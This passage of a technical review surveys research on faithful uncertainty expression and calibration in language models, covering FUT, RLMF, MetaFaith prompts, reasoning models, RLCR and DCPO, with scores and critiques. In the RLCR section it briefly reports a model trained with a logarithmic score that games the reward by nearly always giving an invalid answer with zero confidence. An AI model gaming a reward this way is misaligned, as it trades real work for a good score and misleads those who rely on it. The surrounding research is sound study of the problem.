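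A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that always sounds certain and usually gives the same answer when asked again. The researchers therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results with equal weight. They call this the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A perfect score is 1. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because the faithfulness of each answer equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the ten bands.

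A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would be off by only 0.25 on average, so it would score about 0.75 even though its hedges had nothing to do with its confidence. Researchers usually treat 0.5 as the score for such hedges, but a score between 0.5 and 0.75 is only weak evidence that hedges follow the model's confidence.

In the 2024 tests, five versions of Gemini and GPT scored between 0.52 and 0.57 under an ordinary prompt because they never hedged. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that asking for hedges raises the score by up to 0.2.

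### Training data from the model's own answers

Eikema and colleagues worked with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and with Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1. They took each model straight after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so the results may not carry over to a finished chatbot. The training questions were 5,654 from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works. They built the data as follows:

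1. Draw ten answers to each question, using the model's own probabilities without any setting that favours likelier tokens.
2. Compare each answer with the other nine, using a small language model that detects contradictions. The share that don't contradict it is the confidence.
3. Look up the hedge for that confidence.
4. Add the hedge to the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

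The table of hedges draws on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such words.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | impossible |
| 10 to 20% | almost impossible |
| 20 to 30% | unlikely |
| 30 to 40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40 to 55% | possible |
| 55 to 70% | likely |
| 70 to 80% | quite likely |
| 80 to 90% | very likely |
| 90 to 100% | certain |

The researchers tried two methods for the fourth step. In the woven version, another language model rewrote the answer to include the hedge, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". In the appended version, a template added a sentence such as "It is very likely" after the original answer. Generating the data for both versions took 15 hours in total, and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end GPU.

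### Why relabelling should preserve the answers

If a model answers the bridge question 100 times, it might say 1932 in 50 answers, 1934 in 30 and 1929 in 20. The procedure adds "possible" to every answer of 1932, "unlikely" to every 1934 and "almost impossible" to every 1929. The counts stay the same. A model that learned to reproduce this collection exactly would give each year as often as before, with the right hedge attached.

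The general argument is just as short. Let f be the procedure that adds a hedge to an answer y, and let n be a function that strips an answer down to its bare content. Adding a hedge doesn't change the content, so

n(f(y)) = n(y)

for every answer y. If each answer keeps its content, the distribution over contents has to stay the same too.

This works only because the training data includes the rare answers along with the common ones. Training only on the most common answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did, tends to make a model give that answer more often.

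However, the proof applies to the training data, which a fine-tuned model only approximates. The researchers also balanced the training examples across ten levels of confidence. If this meant discarding some answers to a question more often than others, it would have slightly changed the mix of answers before training began.

The function n relies on a more awkward assumption, that "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1929" gives the same answer as "1929". Most readers would take the sentence as a denial. On the PopQA test questions, the woven version of the 13-billion-parameter model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When it was asked who directed *Two of Us*, its most probable reply was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Eikema and colleagues had to instruct their automatic judge to ignore hedges when comparing answers,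 because it could otherwise treat "almost impossible" as a contradiction.

### Did the answers stay the same?

The researchers checked accuracy with the 13-billion-parameter model on PopQA and on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Test set | Original model | Original, asked to hedge | FUT, woven | FUT, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 23.6% | 24.9% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
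| Natural Questions | 44.7% | 48.0% | 41.4% | 41.1% |
| TriviaQA | 66.1% | 69.2% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Under the same prompt, accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by between about 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. Each test set has only 932 questions, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. Compared with simply asking for hedges, FUT lowered accuracy by as much as 6.9 points. Some of that difference may come from the grading, which counted a reply as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, giving longer replies more chances to be counted as right. Under the same rule, "It is impossible that Woody Allen was the director" would count as correct when Allen was the director.

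Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, so Eikema and colleagues also compared the answers directly. For each PopQA question, they drew 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the tuned one, and used a language model to group the 40 by meaning. They calculated the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The result was close to the distance between two batches of answers from the original model. Appending hedges shifted the answers less than prompting the original model to hedge did.

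This is better evidence than the accuracy figures, but the test could miss a small shift, because two batches of 20 answers from the same model can differ considerably when the answers are spread over many names. The automatic grouping also agreed only moderately with the researchers' own grouping of answers to ten questions, scoring 0.48 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1. FUT probably left most of the distribution intact, with a small loss of accuracy that the theory doesn't predict.

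### How faithful the hedges became

The cMFG scores on PopQA rose for all three models:

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, woven | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| FUT, appended | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to the other two question sets, where the 13-billion-parameter model trained on woven hedges scored 0.76 and 0.77. They also persisted when the researchers changed the method for selecting tokens, with scores between 0.76 and 0.80. For Tülu, training on appended hedges worked no better than asking the original model to hedge. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven hedges are easier to learn because they read more naturally.

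Only the woven OLMo models scored above the 0.75 that a constant "50%" would get, and only slightly. The 13-billion-parameter model used all nine levels of hedge, from "impossible" for 34% of its answers to "certain" for 2%, but that variety adds little to a cMFG score. The researchers also trained a version that outputs a number instead of a hedge, which had the highest score on PopQA, 0.81. None of its 932 confidences was above 80%, so when the model gave the same answer every time, the number was at least 20 points too low. But avoiding the extremes kept the average gap small.

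FUT also made 94 of the 932 answers in the woven version less faithful. Faithfulness fell most for answers that the model gave consistently. The original model had appropriately stated these without a hedge, but the tuned model added doubt. In the appended version, 196 answers had a faithfulness below 0.5, and 72% of those were hedged with "impossible" or "almost impossible" even though the model gave them at least half the time.

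FUT also can't correct or flag consistent errors. If the original model gives the same wrong answer every time, a perfectly tuned model will present it as certain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

### Hedge words have no fixed numerical meaning

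All of this depends on a table that turns percentages into words, and readers don't all interpret those words the same way. Eikema and colleagues replaced all nine hedges, for example using "maybe" instead of "possible" and "good chance" instead of "quite likely". The score was 0.80, slightly higher than with the original words, and it was also 0.80 when they mixed the two sets at random. The model can evidently learn any reasonable vocabulary. But they also adapted the judge's instructions to the new words, so the score measures agreement with the chosen table rather than with readers' own interpretations.

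Hedges could still be useful if each model used them in its own consistent way, because a developer could then work out what "probably" means for that model and translate it. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this consistency on seven sets of questions. They defined a phrase's meaning as the accuracy of the answers that contained it. For instance, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of questions and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase meant about 65% for that set.

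These meanings held up well on new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 8.2%. When the researchers applied them to a different set, the error rose to 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.6% they got by asking the models for a percentage, even though that method used no graded answers. The order of the phrases also changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. Much of the change in meaning followed the difficulty of the questions. Answers with "probably" tended to be right more often on sets where the model was right more often overall.

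Accuracy may be the wrong measure for a hedge meant to express consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore defined the meaning of a phrase as the model's average consistency when it uses that phrase. In tests of 13 models on 11 sets of questions, this average differed from the consistency of individual new statements by 0.08 to 0.16 within a set, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across sets.

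The rank correlations for the order of the phrases were much higher here, at 0.68 or more for most models, but much of that came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation hardly moved for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but it fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer could learn something from whether models like these last two hedge, but much less from which hedge they pick.

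These studies show why a fixed table might help, but they tested models that weren't trained to follow one, so they don't show that FUT's hedges are equally unstable. The tests of FUT on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are encouraging, but both datasets consist of short factual questions, much like the training set.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In a 2026 successor, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues test faithfulness on a wider range of tasks. They first train a model to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each sentence. A second language model then rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with suitable hedges. Developers can change the hedging vocabulary or adapt it to an audience by editing the second model's instructions, without retraining the first model.

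The numbers come from reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes 32 answers, and the training program rewards each one mainly for faithfulness:

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − consistency)²

averaged over the sentences. This reward has a weight of 12. Smaller rewards, with a weight of 1 each, go to correct answers and to confidence that matches correctness, and others enforce the output format. The program strengthens answers that score above the average of their group and weakens those that score below it.

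Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and the metacognitive feedback (the MF in RLMF) is an additional test of self-assessment. After each answer, the program asks the model to rate from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matched its internal confidence. It compares this rating with the share of sentences in which the stated confidence was within 0.10 of the measured consistency:

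Z = 1 − (self-rating − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, which is larger when the model's self-rating is more accurate. For example, a one-sentence answer with a stated confidence of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.75 has an actual share of 1. If the model rates itself at 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.99. If it rates itself at 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the multiplier is 1.36.

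The researchers also revised cMFG. If a model's consistency never falls below 60%, the lower bands are empty, and filling them with a default of 0.5 drags down the score of a perfectly faithful model. Their version, cMFG*, forms groups with equal numbers of answers and weights each group by the range of confidence it covers. A constant "50%" would still score about 0.75 if the model's consistency ran from 0 to 1. These are the averages over ten test sets, which include mathematics, science and reading comprehension:

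| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, cMFG* | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

RLMF was the most faithful method for both Llama and Qwen, and its scores barely changed when the second model turned the numbers into words. Human raters also preferred its hedges to FUT's in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness. The self-assessment made a modest difference for Llama and a very large one for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning left less faithful than before. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning often produced garbled text.

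The comparison is also the most demanding test of whether FUT leaves a model's answers unchanged. FUT did not reduce Llama's average accuracy, but it lowered Qwen's by 17 percentage points, far more than Eikema and colleagues had found with OLMo. This may be because FUT trains on one-sentence answers to factual questions, which could make a model less likely to write out the steps of a mathematics problem.

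However, FUT was at a disadvantage in these tests because its training data came only from PopQA. The RLMF models also did their reinforcement learning on PopQA, but the researchers had first fine-tuned them on about 1,800 examples from all ten tasks, each labelled with the measured consistency. Some of RLMF's success outside PopQA may come from those examples.

RLMF doesn't try to preserve the model's original distribution of answers. It rewards correct answers, so it needs graded answers, and Llama's accuracy rose by ten points. The faithfulness reward could also change the answers, because a model can close the gap between its stated confidence and its consistency by changing either one. If it states 90% confidence in an answer it gives half the time, it can lower the stated confidence to 50% or start giving that answer 90% of the time.

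## System prompts that ask a chatbot to express uncertainty

FUT and RLMF both retrain the model that answers. A developer can instead use the system prompt to ask for hedges. This requires no training, and deleting the request restores the original behaviour. It also works on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change.

A system prompt is worse than a scoring adapter at leaving the answers unchanged. The model processes the prompt before answering, so an instruction about hedging can also change the content. A general instruction contains no information about which questions the model gets wrong, so it can only change how the model uses the information it already has.

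### Simple requests

In *MetaFaith*, researchers at Yale University, Google Research and New York University first measured how much it helps to simply ask a model to express uncertainty. They tested 16 models on ten datasets, including obscure facts, school science, competition mathematics and questions with no answer. They posed each question both on its own and with each of four short requests. One told the model to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer", and another asked it to express its confidence as a human would. They collected 20 further answers to each question and computed the cMFG score, which compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it.

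Without a request to express uncertainty, the models rarely hedged, and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best request for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The second range is a generous estimate, because the researchers picked the best request using the same scores they reported. No request was best for every model. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness had little or no relation to average consistency across the datasets and requests.

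Longer instructions helped slightly more than a simple request. The researchers tried 12 strategies on five models, including a promised reward, a shy personality, and a comparison with a light bulb that dims when the model is unsure. Worked examples with written-out reasoning did best, raising the average score by 0.02 to 0.08 over the simple request. The shy personality lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

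Another strategy came closer to separating the hedge from the answer. The model first answered normally, then received a second message with instructions to reword its reply to show how confident it was. This improved the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini by 0.04 and 0.07, but didn't help any of the three open models.

### Prompts written by another model

*MetaFaith* is named after its method, which uses one language model to write system prompts for others. In a "master prompt", the researchers described a strategy for making any chatbot's wording match its uncertainty and asked for ten system prompts that would do this. For each strategy, they gave the master prompt to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 20 system prompts in total.

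One strategy is to ask the chatbot to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another is to tell the chatbot it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", a term from psychology for how well a person's confidence tracks their performance. The most successful strategy combines this statement with a list of 17 phrases and their probabilities, such as "almost certain" (0.92), "probably" (0.69), "about even" (0.51) and "little chance" (0.13). The probabilities come from a survey of how people interpret the phrases.

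The researchers tested the resulting prompts on 14 chatbots and kept the simple request in the question. The table gives averages over the ten datasets for six of them.

| Model | cMFG, no request | cMFG, simple request | cMFG, metacognitive prompt | Accuracy, simple request | Accuracy, metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 45% | 45% |
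| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 48% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 36% | 32% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 49% | 50% |

All 14 chatbots improved, and the average score varied little across the 20 prompts. A developer can therefore reuse one of these prompts across models and subjects, whereas IBM restricts its Granite adapter to a single model's answers.

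The paper's headline improvement of up to 61% is Tülu's rise from 0.39 to 0.63. Part of that rise may come from how the score is calculated. On two sets of multiple-choice science and exam questions, Tülu started at 0.13 and 0.14. When each answer makes a single claim and all ten bands of confidence contain answers, the lowest possible score is 0.25, because an answer with 50% confidence can't be off by more than 0.5. Scores below that probably mean that some bands were empty and counted as zero. On the other eight datasets, Tülu rose from 0.46 to 0.64, an improvement of about 41%.

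The average scores for all 14 chatbots are also below the roughly 0.75 that a chatbot can get by always stating 50% confidence. The prompts clearly made the chatbots less uniformly certain, but the scores are weaker evidence that the chatbots hedged on the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

Compared with the simple request, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of four percentage points for both OLMo 2 models to a gain of eight for Qwen2.5 7B, with an average gain of about one. The system prompt therefore changed some of the answers, at least for the models with large shifts. Counting the changed answers would require comparing the answers directly, as Eikema and colleagues did for FUT.

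The researchers also had three graduate students in language technology compare the metacognitive prompt with the simple request. For 120 cases, the students read three answers from each version and chose the version that conveyed its uncertainty more helpfully and reliably. They preferred the metacognitive prompt 83% of the time and agreed closely with one another. Seeing three answers let them notice when a chatbot contradicted itself. But the researchers told them to ignore whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that the hedges would help readers avoid errors.

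### Faithfulness can conflict with correctness

As with FUT, a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as faithful if it sounds certain. Adding doubt to such an answer improves calibration but reduces faithfulness.

*MetaFaith* tested three calibration methods, combined with the simple request, on four models and four datasets. The methods were temperature scaling, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), and Fact-and-Reflection (FaR). SAR computes confidence from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. FaR has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence.

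The simple request alone scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Scores fell to between 0.17 and 0.29 with FaR and to between 0.10 and 0.17 with SAR. Temperature scaling raised the score in eight of the 16 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in five.

The researchers conclude that improving calibration can harm faithfulness, which is possible in principle when errors are consistent. The size of the fall in faithfulness is less convincing. Nearly all of the SAR and FaR scores are below 0.25, so empty bands probably account for much of the fall. SAR only computes a number and doesn't rewrite the answer, so its low scores more likely mean that its numbers didn't match the existing wording than that the hedges became worse.

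### The reliability of AI judges

A cMFG score depends on a language model's ratings of how decisive each answer sounds. *MetaFaith* used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and tested it by adding hedges to 300 short answers and comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67, and it was 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated, so the judge's ratings account for a little less than half of the variation in people's ratings.

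The correlation depends heavily on the judge's instructions. With the scoring instructions from the 2024 study by Yona and colleagues, it was only 0.21 on the short answers. A difference in cMFG between two papers may therefore come from their judges.

The judge's instructions also overlap with the best system prompts. They include example ratings of 0.689 for "probably" and 0.506 for "about even", almost the same as the probabilities in the prompts' list of phrases, so a chatbot that follows the list will naturally agree with the judge. However, this explains only a small part of the improvement. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the list alone, 0.72 with the statement about metacognitive sensitivity alone, and 0.75 with both. For Llama 3.1 70B, the statement alone did as well as both together.

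The other half of the score, consistency, also has problems. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini who wrote *The New Troy*, it replied that the author was uncertain, and 20 further replies were much the same. The scoring procedure treated this agreement as a confidence of 1.0, gave the reply a decisiveness of 0.35, and so counted it as unfaithful. But the chatbot evidently didn't know that Alexandre Dumas was the author, and a reader would have understood from its reply that it didn't know.

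### Reasoning models

Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the metacognitive prompt works on two such models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. They used five datasets covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, law and multi-step puzzles.

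They split the reasoning into steps and had a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how decisive each step sounded. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short texts and 0.63 on long ones. They then compared the judge's ratings with three measures of the model's confidence. The first uses token probabilities. The second combines token probabilities with the model's internal states and carries confidence forward from earlier steps. The third has the model continue the reasoning ten times from the same point and measures the share of continuations that agree with the original step.

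The table shows averages over the five datasets. Faithfulness is the cMFG* score, the version that covers only the range of confidence the model has.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Faithfulness, token probabilities | Faithfulness, internal states | Faithfulness, repeated continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, no request | 50% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, metacognitive prompt | 55% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
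| QwQ-32B, no request | 58% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, metacognitive prompt | 59% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The prompt, which was meant to affect only the expression of uncertainty, left faithfulness almost unchanged by every measure. Its main effect on DeepSeek was to raise accuracy on competition mathematics from 63% to 77%.

This doesn't settle whether such prompts work on reasoning chatbots, because Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning, not the final answer. A chatbot could hedge its answer faithfully after reasoning that sounded too sure or too hesitant. The results also depended on how confidence was measured. Over whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one based on repeated continuations. A prompt that improved faithfulness by one measure might not improve it by another.

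### Sensitivity to wording

Metacognitive prompts with different wordings had similar average scores, but an average over thousands of answers can stay stable while the confidence in individual answers changes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in different words. One version asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was right, and the other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1.

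These versions changed the confidence by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 compared with the original question, and moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. An application that showed answers above that threshold and sent the rest to a person for checking would show different answers depending on the wording. Some of the movement in Sonnet's scores may be random, because Meyer and colleagues couldn't set its sampling temperature to zero. Each model made only eight or nine errors, too few to establish which wording best identifies them.

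Explicit warnings can have little effect. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice medical questions and asked them to state their confidence. The researchers added increasingly strong notes, from a remark that some details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might be insufficient and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain.

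| Model | Accuracy, no note | Accuracy, strongest note | Confidence, no note | Confidence, strongest note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 80% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 68% | 90% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 75% | 91% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 99% | 97% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the stable confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. That interpretation doesn't seem to fit GPT-5, because the notes didn't remove anything from the questions, its accuracy didn't fall, and its confidence was about right throughout. The other four models were overconfident from the start, and the warnings did little to correct them. Mistral was still 97% confident on average while getting half of the questions wrong.

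A prompt that lowers confidence may still not help to identify errors. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs from six published cause-and-effect diagrams. The five prompt styles were variable names alone, names with definitions, a request for brief reasoning, worked examples, and examples with reasoning. Every style also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100.

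No style gave the best calibration for every model and diagram. Asking a small Gemma model for brief reasoning reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence on three of the diagrams by moving that confidence closer to the model's average accuracy. It didn't consistently improve AUROC, which measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

On this task, wrong answers tended to come with higher stated confidence than right ones. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Kumar and colleagues got better results by taking the majority answer across the five prompt styles and using the share of styles that agreed with it as the confidence instead. This gave an AUROC of 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.77 for the larger ones. With only six diagrams, the advantage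 wasn't statistically significant, and the method requires five answers to every question.

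## Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence

During reinforcement learning, a program grades the model's answers and can compare each grade with the confidence the model stated. Unlike a system prompt, this training can therefore supply information about which questions the model gets wrong. In RLMF, Liu and colleagues mainly rewarded stated confidence that matched the model's consistency. The methods in this section reward confidence that matches the grades, so they aim for calibration instead of faithfulness.

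The same training also aims to improve the answers, so they are expected to change. A fairer test is whether the answers are worse after training with the confidence reward than after training for correctness alone.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known result and 0 if it doesn't.

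The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, often between 8 and 32, and each response gets an advantage that compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training program then makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of other responses less probable, and it limits the size of each update. If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

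### Why rewarding correctness alone breeds overconfidence

A reward based only on correctness does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and, as on most benchmarks, "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Mehul Damani, a researcher quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, says this gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

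Training can also concentrate the model's token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response. They present this as the only optimum, although any mixture of right responses would earn just as much. Still, the reward does not prevent this concentration, and a model that becomes this certain on its training questions may be equally certain when it gets new ones wrong.

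They observed this in a GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence seems to have been computed from token probabilities, because the error figures reported with it match the paper's results for that measure.

The run improved calibration on one measure and worsened it on another. Over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, closer to the model's high confidence, so the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But Ma and colleagues also report the error for overconfident groups of answers alone, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, that error can't be larger than the ECE, so they probably calculated it differently.

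Training had a clearer effect on stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as the model became more accurate, but AUROC also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, so the stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### RLCR, a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make one change to the reward. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

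reward = y − (q − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence gets −0.01.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for reporting 0.7, 0.45 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.40 for reporting 1. With honest reporting, the average reward is p², which increases with p. The reward therefore still favors accuracy, averaging 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

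The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. An answer with an accurate confidence of 70% would earn −0.21 on average.

The type of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average even with honest confidence, which is again worse than a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score chose −1 almost every time, so it had an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of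 0%. The model trained with the Brier penalty made real predictions, with 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

The proof describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, which training may not reach. The reward also gives less incentive to solve hard problems than easy ones. At a stated confidence of q, being right earns 2q more than being wrong, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. GRPO can offset some of this difference between questions because it divides by the standard deviation.

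#### Results in and out of the training domain

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. They trained another version on mathematics.

| Training set | Test sets | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR |
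|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six others | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five others | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Within the training domain, RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination and had little effect on accuracy. On other subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) remained above 0.2. The model could also state high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

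MIT EECS reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. The results support this only outside the training domain, where the expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. Within the training domain, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 for HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 for mathematics, because the model became more accurate.

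The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the model rewarded only for correctness wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

#### GRPO's scaling can distort confidence

Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can make a model overconfident when it predicts uncertain events, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

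For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a group of forecasts clusters tightly around 80%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is smaller for the slightly higher forecasts, so they earn more reward. If it doesn't, the lower forecasts earn more, and the differences in reward are four times as large. The upward push is four times as common but a quarter as strong, so the two pushes cancel out and the forecasts stay around 80%. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong. The upward one is still four times as common, so the forecasts drift towards 100%.

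*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, adds that dividing by the standard deviation can flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, as well as cause overconfidence. Honest forecasts remain optimal only if the standard deviation is the same for every possible outcome. The calculation doesn't apply exactly to question answering, where a group can contain both right and wrong answers, but it shows that a proof about the reward may not hold once the algorithm rescales the reward.

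### DCPO, separate rewards for answers and confidence

RLCR combines both aims in one number, which affects every token of the response. A right answer with a poorly chosen confidence therefore gets less reinforcement than it deserves. Ma and colleagues avoid this with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The tokens of the reasoning and the answer get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. The tokens of the confidence, which comes last, get a reward of their own:

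confidence reward = −|q − t|

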